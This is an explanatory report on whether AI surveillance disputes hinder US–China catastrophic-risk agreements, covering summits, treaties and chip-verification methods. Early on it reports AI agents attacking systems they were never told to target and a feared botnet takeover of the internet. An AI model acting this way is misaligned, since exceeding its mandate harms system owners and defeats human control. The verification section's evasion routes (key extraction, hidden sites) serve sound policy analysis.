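# Is Surveillance the Real Obstacle to a US–China Agreement on Catastrophic AI Risks?

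## What is the surveillance dispute, and what agreement might it block?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and in 2026 their governments resumed discussing the dangers after a two-year break. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that year in China in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Some politicians, and many people inside the AI industry, hope these contacts will lead to a catastrophic-risk agreement, meaning a US–China understanding to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it. Some suspect that the surveillance dispute will get in the way. This is the disagreement over whether states may use AI for mass monitoring and social scoring of their own people. The Chinese state uses AI to watch its population, and Western human rights groups want to outlaw the practice.

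Worries about catastrophe centre on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies build them with very large amounts of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. The more familiar danger is misuse. In a letter released with House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), 29 House members named a deadly pathogen and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system does something its makers never asked for and they cannot stop or correct it in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm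 could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

### Watching a population

State surveillance with AI combines several tools, most of them unremarkable on their own. Face recognition matches passers-by against stored photographs, location tracking follows phones and cars, and other software logs what people buy, post and read. Data fusion then links all these records to one named person. This step makes the system powerful, because a purchase or journey that means nothing alone can become a reason for a police visit. Oiwan Lam notes in Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) that Chinese social media users complain of police visits after buying things as ordinary as a camera drone.

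The best-known case is Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. State security agencies there have combined face recognition, the collection of biometric data and the interception of communications, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the AI competition with China. Lam adds that under a system called grid management, local monitors work alongside the machines to help the authorities prevent trouble. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and lobbies for tighter chip controls, so it is not a neutral source, but many others agree with it on the basic facts. The methods are still developing. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, includes a study of language models that monitor public opinion in minority languages.

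*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) defines social scoring as a government's assigning citizens a secret score for their compliance with official norms. China's social credit system is messier than that. Practice Source's *AI regulation and human rights* describes an interlocking set of financial blacklists, regulatory scoring and local experiments. But people on the courts' list of "dishonest persons" can lose access to online payment and travel bookings, as Lam recounts.

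A red line is an AI use or behaviour that is prohibited under all circumstances. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives mass surveillance of public spaces as an example of a forbidden use. Nobody may deploy a system for that purpose, even if it is capable of it. A forbidden behaviour is something the system itself must not do, whatever its user wants. The EU's AI Act mainly restricts uses. It outlaws social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and some real-time biometric identification.

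A ban on uses would therefore restrict the state, which is awkward because China's AI laws put duties on companies and, as Lam observes, do not restrict state power. A ban on behaviours could leave the state unrestricted. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight other contributors, lists "no unauthorized surveillance" among possible limits on AI systems. That wording would do little to restrict a government that authorises its own surveillance.

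Campaigners would want more than that. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which defends freedom of expression, identifies three reasons that people commonly give for banning face recognition and similar tools: they make mistakes, they carry risks to human rights that no safeguard can remove, and they deepen the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals. More accurate software would address only the first problem, and might make the other two worse.

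Western governments also use AI for surveillance, and China has had its own critics of the practice. Lam points out that British police have bought face-recognition technology that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza, and that American authorities have used AI to find and arrest undocumented immigrants. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have noted that Anthropic's own red line covers the mass domestic surveillance *of Americans*. In China, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected in 2019 to face recognition in the Beijing subway and later to a national cyber ID. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and that state media attacked Lao.

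### Two other things that go by the same name

Arguments about AI and China often conflate three very different activities called "surveillance". The dispute here is about a state watching its own population.

Spying on other states is a separate issue from China's surveillance of its own people. In September 2023, news broke that British police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Days later, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China was welcome at the British government's AI safety summit, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*. Espionage feeds distrust, but China could end either its espionage or its monitoring of Uyghurs without ending the other.

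Another kind of surveillance is monitoring compliance with an agreement, which specialists call verification. It might mean counting chips, inspecting data centres or placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents these tools as a way for the two countries to slow down together without naively trusting each other. An agreement needs more of this kind of surveillance. Seventeen senators wrote to Trump in September 2026 asking for "oversight and monitoring", by which they meant the monitoring of AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter.

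### Five possible agreements

Whether the dispute could block "an agreement" depends heavily on which agreement. Five candidates are in circulation, and they run from very modest to very demanding:

1. An incident channel, a direct line on which each government warns the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The two sides agreed to set one up at the Washington summit, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. It requires neither country to build or use AI any differently.
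2. A shared statement of principle. In 2024 the two governments agreed that a human, never an AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, an episode that the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recalls. The Shenzhen meeting produced a broader understanding about humans and military AI, though neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.
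3. An exchange of testing methods, in which each side shows the other how it checks frontier models for dangerous abilities. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes a regular working group for this. There would be something to exchange: the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic cofounder, Jack Clark, found the results similar to his company's.
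4. Verified limits on development. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition under US and Chinese leadership would cap the size of training runs, which it would measure in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations that a run performs), and would track AI chips to catch anyone who went over.
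5. A worldwide treaty on red lines, binding many states to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments for a political agreement of this kind by the end of 2026.

Only the treaty on red lines would normally have to mention domestic surveillance. The OECD essay's list of forbidden uses includes mass surveillance and social scoring alongside lethal autonomous weapons, so negotiators who started from such a list would face the dispute immediately. Governments can install a telephone line without taking a position on face recognition. Verified limits are an in-between case. An agreement on them could leave out cameras and policing, but it would tie the United States into a long and intrusive bargain with the Chinese government. If that agreement were a treaty, two thirds of the senators present would have to vote for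 it, and senators who care about Chinese repression could then raise the issue even if the text left it out.

### The claim, and who makes it

The strongest form of the claim is that China will not sign a text that condemns its security practices, and Western publics will not accept one that doesn't mention them. If both are true, no wording will be acceptable to both, however much the two governments fear a rogue AI.

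There is good support for the claim about China. Wang argues that Beijing counts ideological control and regime security as core parts of "AI safety". The standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 support this. They are presented as safety standards, but they include filtering training data to control what models say, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that they follow the Party's existing practice of information control. A ban on mass surveillance would require Beijing to treat as dangerous something it now considers part of safety. China could also refuse a ban on grounds of national sovereignty. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford when he wrote *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces how Chinese statements moved from asking for rules suited to "national conditions" to naming sovereignty as a principle in its own right.

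However, China did endorse UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for an end to mass surveillance and, as Huang remarks, would have banned China's own practices. That recommendation is not binding, and China would presumably not sign a condemnation of surveillance that carried consequences.

The Western half has fewer defenders than one might expect. The clearest is the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group, which wrote in *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) that guardrails "cannot come at the expense of ignoring" Chinese censorship, surveillance and repression. Wang warns that negotiators who take Beijing's priorities for those of all Chinese people risk reinforcing the system that silences the rest. But Wang also calls some cooperation necessary, and HRF asks for caution without predicting that talks will fail. The politician who came closest to the full position is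 Liz Truss, the former British prime minister. In October 2023 Truss urged the government to withdraw China's invitation to the London-organised AI summit, arguing that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control". Truss also argued that China would not keep to anything it agreed, as HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported.

People assume the claim more often than they argue for it. None of these writers sets out the whole argument, from Chinese surveillance through Western opinion to a failed agreement on catastrophic risks. Many people who dislike the surveillance still favor working with China on AI risks. Huang advised democracies to concentrate on shared security concerns, such as the risks of frontier models, and thought they could do so without compromising on ethics. The Center for American Progress calls China the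 top exporter of surveillance equipment but still urges talks. It thinks the Party's preoccupation with staying in power could even help, since an AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Party too. In September 2026, the 29 House members and the 17 senators listed what they wanted from Beijing, and neither list mentioned how China polices its citizens. Letters from Democrats in Congress are weak evidence about Western publics, but they show that elected politicians can ask for such an agreement without making surveillance a condition.

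Surveillance is a real obstacle to agreement if settling the dispute between Beijing and its critics would make a deal clearly more likely, even with the chip controls, the race for leadership and the mutual suspicion unchanged. If those other barriers would still stop the negotiators, surveillance is not a real obstacle in this sense, however strongly people feel about it. The answer may differ between a hotline linking the two governments and a worldwide treaty. Surveillance could also fail this test and still make agreement harder indirectly, for example if fear of Chinese-style policing is part of what makes Americans so determined to stay ahead.

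## Has surveillance stopped any US–China AI talks or texts so far?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly blamed surveillance for the failure of a round of AI talks or for its own refusal to sign a text, and the two have barely discussed the subject. In three years of meetings, their officials have clashed over chips and have not agreed on what to call the technology they are discussing. The one American complaint in the AI talks that might have covered the monitoring of Chinese citizens was vague, and could equally have been about hacking.

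### From Woodside to Busan, 2023–2025

The official AI talks grew out of a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House's summary of the meeting, Biden also raised human rights abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, but this didn't stop Xi from agreeing to the talks.

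US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a single day, 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese delegation included people from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania and whose job was managing relations with the United States.

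The two sides issued no joint statement. In the American readout, the National Security Council called the discussion candid and constructive and said the United States had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side was likely to address the other's complaint. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable, and the Chinese readout did not mention the complaint about misuse.

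The Americans never said whether "misuse" included surveillance. In the same briefing before the meeting, officials had accused Beijing of deploying AI in civilian, military and national security work in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. That sounds more like a reference to weapons and cyberattacks than to cameras in Xinjiang, though a Chinese official could reasonably have heard both. This is the closest any official AI session on the public record has come to addressing surveillance.

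The Biden administration left office without a second round of AI talks. When Beijing breaks off talks over a grievance, it tends to announce the grievance. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and several military contacts in response to a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House.

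The one substantive US–China result on AI during the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment. It does not define human control or include any means of verification, and neither military had to change anything it had admitted to doing.

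When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, they talked mostly about tariffs and rare earths. Xi listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious disease among the fields where the two countries might cooperate, and Trump told reporters that chips had come up. They reached no agreement on AI safety, and neither side mentioned surveillance in its public account.

### The three summits of 2026

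The Beijing summit in May 2026 led to no separate AI session before the autumn. By September, the two governments could point mainly to commercial results, including a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and plans for joint boards on trade and investment. 凤凰网's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix, lists these results. On 20 September, trade negotiators met for about eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York and formally discussed AI for the first time. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side.

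Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry describing the talks as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". That setting probably matters for surveillance, because neither government usually argues about human rights in a forum run by a finance minister and a vice-premier responsible for trade, and nobody present was responsible for raising them.

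The Phoenix commentator Lü Ningsi believed that the Americans had proposed both the dialogue and the arrangement for reporting incidents. Lü said they had also made clear that the dialogue did not cover export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese side confirmed only that a dialogue had taken place.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' accounts of what it produced on AI agree on the essentials:

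- They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November.
- They would set up the incident channel.

The two governments differ on the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (American fact sheet, quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and never mentions a change of term. Since the two governments published different versions of even the name, their silence on how the channel would work is less surprising. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to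 report, or what a notification would contain.

China's foreign ministry also announced a future memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, in a one-page statement that ABC News described as light on details. Washington would not accept limits on its own companies. Trump said at the time that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side's published account of the September agreement mentions how a state may use AI on its own people.

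The plans for the next round didn't mention surveillance either. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted to agree on the main dangers, and he named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞. In a speech on 10 November, he added the aim of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

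玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to state television, gave a Chinese version of the agenda in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026). People involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the post's writer that there was very little time in September, so the specifics would have to wait until November. The post forecast progress in three areas. The two sides would work out a common scale of AI risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would settle the rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and what should happen to a government that failed to report. They would also place AI in a wider diplomatic framework, in which China could take a full part and more countries would be heard.

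Both agendas cover runaway models and incident reports, but neither covers how the state uses AI. The closest either comes to the control of information is the Chinese post's remark that deepfakes could damage public trust, which is a concern about AI's effect on society.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, in which Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against the technology's "safety risks" and keep it under human control. A longer English version from Xinhua, published the same evening, has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, so the two leaders could endorse the same sentence with quite different dangers in mind. The ambiguity is convenient for the Chinese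 government, which counts control of information as part of AI safety.

The most specific result of the meeting is known mainly from the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview the next day in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he gave a narrower version of the commitment, "no major military operation" without a human. Unlike the first version, this might not cover a drone choosing a single target. Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua reported only Xi's general line about human control and did not mention the military.

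BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, and that Trump described a conversation about superintelligence that never reached a definition of it. The Chinese readout does not include the word "guardrails." Disputes over chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and Washington had tightened its chip rules only days before the summit.

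### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

The public record does not settle whether surveillance has stopped any talks or texts. Both governments had promised a session in November, and Bessent had said in September that senior officials would hold it in Shenzhen. By 10 November, he was saying that the leaders' own meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, two days before that meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

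Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview afterwards, Bessent called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements and did not mention a separate meeting of experts or officials on AI. Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

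The two sides appear to have published nothing on the matters they had put off until November. Neither government has said publicly what triggers an alert or who answers it. Nothing suggests that surveillance was the cause. The timetable was tight, and much of the diplomatic effort was going into trade, where the two sides were no more successful. American officials had warned before the trip that it would not bring a tariff agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

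### What each power has signed

Multilateral texts are a better test because some of them mention surveillance and the record of who accepted them is public. Besides the best-known texts, the table includes two from the UN General Assembly and the only binding treaty in the group.

| Text | Surveillance language | United States | China | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Rejects AI for mass surveillance and social scoring | Not a member at the time | Accepted | No |
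| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | None; mentions human rights and privacy | Signed | Signed | No |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (March 2024) | None by name; opposes AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Proposed it | Co-sponsored | No |
| Blueprint for Action, military AI summit, Seoul (2024) | None on domestic monitoring | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Asks that surveillance laws comply with international law | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No |
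| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | No ban; exempts national security | Signed | Outside the negotiations | Yes |
| Paris AI summit statement (2025) | None | Refused | Signed | No |
| Pathways to Action, military AI summit, A Coruña (2026) | None on domestic monitoring | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |

The UNESCO Recommendation has the plainest wording of the eight texts. Its section on proportionality states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China endorsed the Recommendation despite its own practices, and UNESCO's members adopted it by acclamation.

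Accepting it required little of governments, though. The Recommendation does not define mass surveillance, so a government can agree that it is wrong and still describe its own cameras as public security. States report on their own progress, and there are no inspections. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not there to press for anything stronger. It rejoined in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration announced a second withdrawal, to take effect at the end of December 2026.

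Beijing reacts very differently when a text names China. In October 2022 the United States, Britain and others asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate the UN human rights office's report on Xinjiang. China lobbied hard against the proposal, which lost by 19 votes to 17, whereas a general condemnation of mass surveillance passed without a vote. Beijing seems to object most to being accused itself. Chinese diplomats could accept a red line on surveillance if it named no one and had no means of verification, but that is not the kind campaigners want.

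The refusals had causes other than surveillance. In September 2024, China did not endorse the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit on military AI, although it had backed a looser call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The Blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a shorter sentence that covered only the decision itself. Neither text addressed domestic policing, and the military scope and precision of the commitments appear to have mattered instead.

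The Paris summit in February 2025 is a less clear case. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States did not. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation, but he also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their surveillance and that countries would regret partnering with them. That warning is weak evidence that surveillance was behind the American refusal, because the statement made no demands about surveillance and the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China only 15 months earlier. Between the two summits, the administration in Washington had changed, and with it the American attitude to international rules on AI.

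A year later, in A Coruña, Spain, about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed another text on military AI, but neither the US nor China did. So China has accepted the two texts in the table that explicitly mention surveillance, while one or both powers have turned down three that say nothing about monitoring a population. If surveillance wording decided whether the two powers accepted a text, we would expect the opposite pattern. But eight texts is a small sample, and the surveillance wording in those two didn't require anyone to switch off any system.

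### Why was it missing from the bilateral talks?

The governments may not have cared enough about the subject to raise it, or both may have kept it out because they knew it would wreck the talks.

Chips are a useful comparison because Washington deliberately kept them out of the talks, and there is public evidence that it did. China complained about American restrictions in its Geneva readout, and the Americans made it known in 2026 that chip controls were not on the dialogue's agenda. The only similar evidence found for surveillance is the word "misuse" in 2024. No official on either side has described asking to discuss surveillance or refusing to. The simplest explanation for 2026 is that the Trump administration never tried to raise it. Biden had raised Xinjiang with Xi and still got a promise of AI talks. China monitored its population under both presidents, so the difference was in American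 interest in complaining about it, and a later president could complain again.

That does not rule out a tacit bargain. Experienced diplomats leave out what they know the other side will reject, and they need no written agreement to do so. The UNESCO text contains a small hint of this. The paragraph that rejects mass surveillance also calls for a human to make the final decision where lives are at stake. The idea of a human final decision has since appeared in two understandings between the United States and China, in Lima and, by Bessent's account, in Shenzhen, but the rejection of mass surveillance has appeared in none. Negotiators looking for common ground probably chose the principle that was easy to accept and avoided the one that would have started a fight.

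For the agreements reached so far, it hardly matters whether the two governments left surveillance out deliberately. If they could leave it out and still announce an incident channel, surveillance was not a real obstacle to that announcement.

The surveillance dispute did hinder cooperation in one neighbouring area, drug control. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, citing its part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs. Beijing protested that the sanction hindered its work to identify fentanyl, and for years cited it as a reason not to do more against the drug trade. Taiwan again played a part, since China formally suspended cooperation on drugs after Pelosi's visit there in 2022. But when Biden and Xi revived that cooperation at Woodside, Washington took the institute off the blacklist.

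The forensic institute's case suggests where trouble could start in an AI agreement. Criticism of surveillance had not blocked cooperation by itself, but a sanction on a body whose help the Americans needed did. SenseTime, a Chinese AI developer, has been on the same blacklist since 2019 for its alleged role in Xinjiang. If an exchange of testing methods involved companies like SenseTime, Americans might not be legally allowed to share the tools. The case also shows that an administration can lift such a sanction in exchange for something it wants badly enough.

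The United States and China have so far attempted only the lightest kinds of agreement, a warning line and statements of principle, and neither has required negotiators to specify which Chinese practices it would prohibit. The two countries have never negotiated a binding AI treaty with each other, and UNESCO's soft wording is a poor guide to one. The Council of Europe's convention binds its parties, so it gives some idea of how governments negotiate binding terms. Its drafters, most of them from European democracies, did not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. China had no part in writing that exemption, but it would almost certainly want a similar one in any binding agreement. American negotiators would have little reason to object, since they have intelligence agencies to protect too.

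## Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

A binding agreement would also need a way for each government to check that the other was complying, which no US–China text on AI has included so far. The incident channel and the statements about human control can work without such checks, but limits on how companies train their models would need them, because a government that kept to the limits while its rival cheated might permanently lose its lead. Researchers have outlined many methods of checking, but only the crudest are ready to use, and most of those require letting foreigners into buildings that hold secrets.

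### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Inspection was a problem for arms control long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to stop an expensive arms race because inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In their account, states refuse because a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack it. An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side becomes easy to beat, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

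Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to bring down the regime at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that did not exist.

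Coe and Vaynman turn the argument into a model of one state that may arm in secret and a rival that tries to notice. If the rival has only spies and satellites, the two can make a deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The symbols mean:

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and k is what the effort costs.
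- τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. It is also the largest reward for good behaviour that the rival can afford.
- W is the cheater's payoff once it has the new weapons, and V is its payoff if the deal collapses first.
- δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period against the present one.

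As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.2, S 1, W 8, V 4 and k 0.1. The expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.62. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which reaches 0.62 when τ is about 0.61. So the deal would hold without inspectors if spies and satellites had at least about a 61% chance of noticing cheating. If they had only a 40% chance, the suspected state would have to admit inspectors for the deal to hold.

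Allowing inspections adds another condition. The rival's payoff from exploiting what the inspectors learn, plus the inspected state's payoff from expelling them and arming, must not exceed the total value at stake, which is 10 in this example. Suppose the rival would get 5 from a conflict if it knew only what its spies had told it. The limit on this payoff is about 5.3, so the deal survives if inspections raise it to 5.1. If they raise it to 5.5, the deal fails even if the inspectors would catch all cheating, because no division of the gains would keep both sides in it. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

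Past agreements fit the pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how little ammunition and equipment it had. In the 1960s and 1970s, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections. Mobile missiles were harder to check, and in the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive but narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type but reveal nothing about the other missiles made there.

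AI is a mixed case. Coe and Vaynman expect the most difficulty when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods or close to other secrets. AI chips are civilian goods, and the same rack can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. It may also hold a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copied them would have the product. But private companies own many of the buildings, and a tour of a commercial data centre reveals less about national defence than a tour of an air base. Inspectors could probably count the chips in a hall without learning much else of value, but finding out what the chips are computing could reveal a great deal.

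### Chips, buildings, training runs and tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three jobs. Inspectors have to find the AI chips, check that the chips they know about are not being used for a large training run, and check that a country's safety test results come from the right model. The survey assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade these checks. Against such a state, the methods stand roughly as follows.

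| What to check | Usable now | Needs more development | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Registers, inspectors' counts, cameras | Chips that securely report their own location | Smuggling; copying a chip's secret key |
| Whether there are hidden data centres | Satellites and power records for large sites; spies, whistleblowers | Ways to find small sites | Small, scattered or underground sites |
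| What the chips are doing | Resident inspectors; cutting the power | Network taps, tamper-proof sensors, re-running samples of work | Splitting a run across many sites; disguising it as permitted work |
| Whether model tests are genuine | Tests under inspectors' supervision | Secure hardware that runs only code both sides approve | Presenting a different model |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large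 and complex to build unnoticed, at least for the next few years.

But millions of chips have already left the factories, and no government kept a central list. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more detective work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That would cap the largest secret cluster at roughly a million chips, which is a very high limit.

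Chips could help by reporting their location. A trusted server sends a signal and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for American chips sold abroad, along with video inspections and short-notice demands to send a particular chip back. It presents export enforcement as a trial run for later treaties. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip. Someone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer from the right place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable state. The proposal also faces political difficulty because Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing tracking devices.

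If a government hid chips before the count began, the other side would have to find the building that held them. Satellites are good at finding large sites. Size is usually measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooler found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

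Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A container of chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. A state that wanted to could put them in a mine, generate its own power and pass the digging off as civil engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s under such conditions, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding chips underwater is possible in principle but much harder than hiding them underground, where technicians can reach the machines to repair them.

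### Finding out what a chip is doing

Even a complete map of the world's chips would not show what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the data centre logs every job and an inspector repeats a sample to see whether the results match. If the verified entries account for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours are left for a secret training run. But the inspector needs the developer's code and data, and a computer that both governments trust to run them. Building such a computer is still an open problem.

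A cruder method requires no access to the code. Inspectors could restrict the data connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because text requires little bandwidth, but the groups could not exchange the much larger volumes of data that a joint training run needs. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the restriction targets the forbidden activity and exposes little else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to keep a reliable record of everything that enters and leaves a cluster when the two sides have no processor that both trust.

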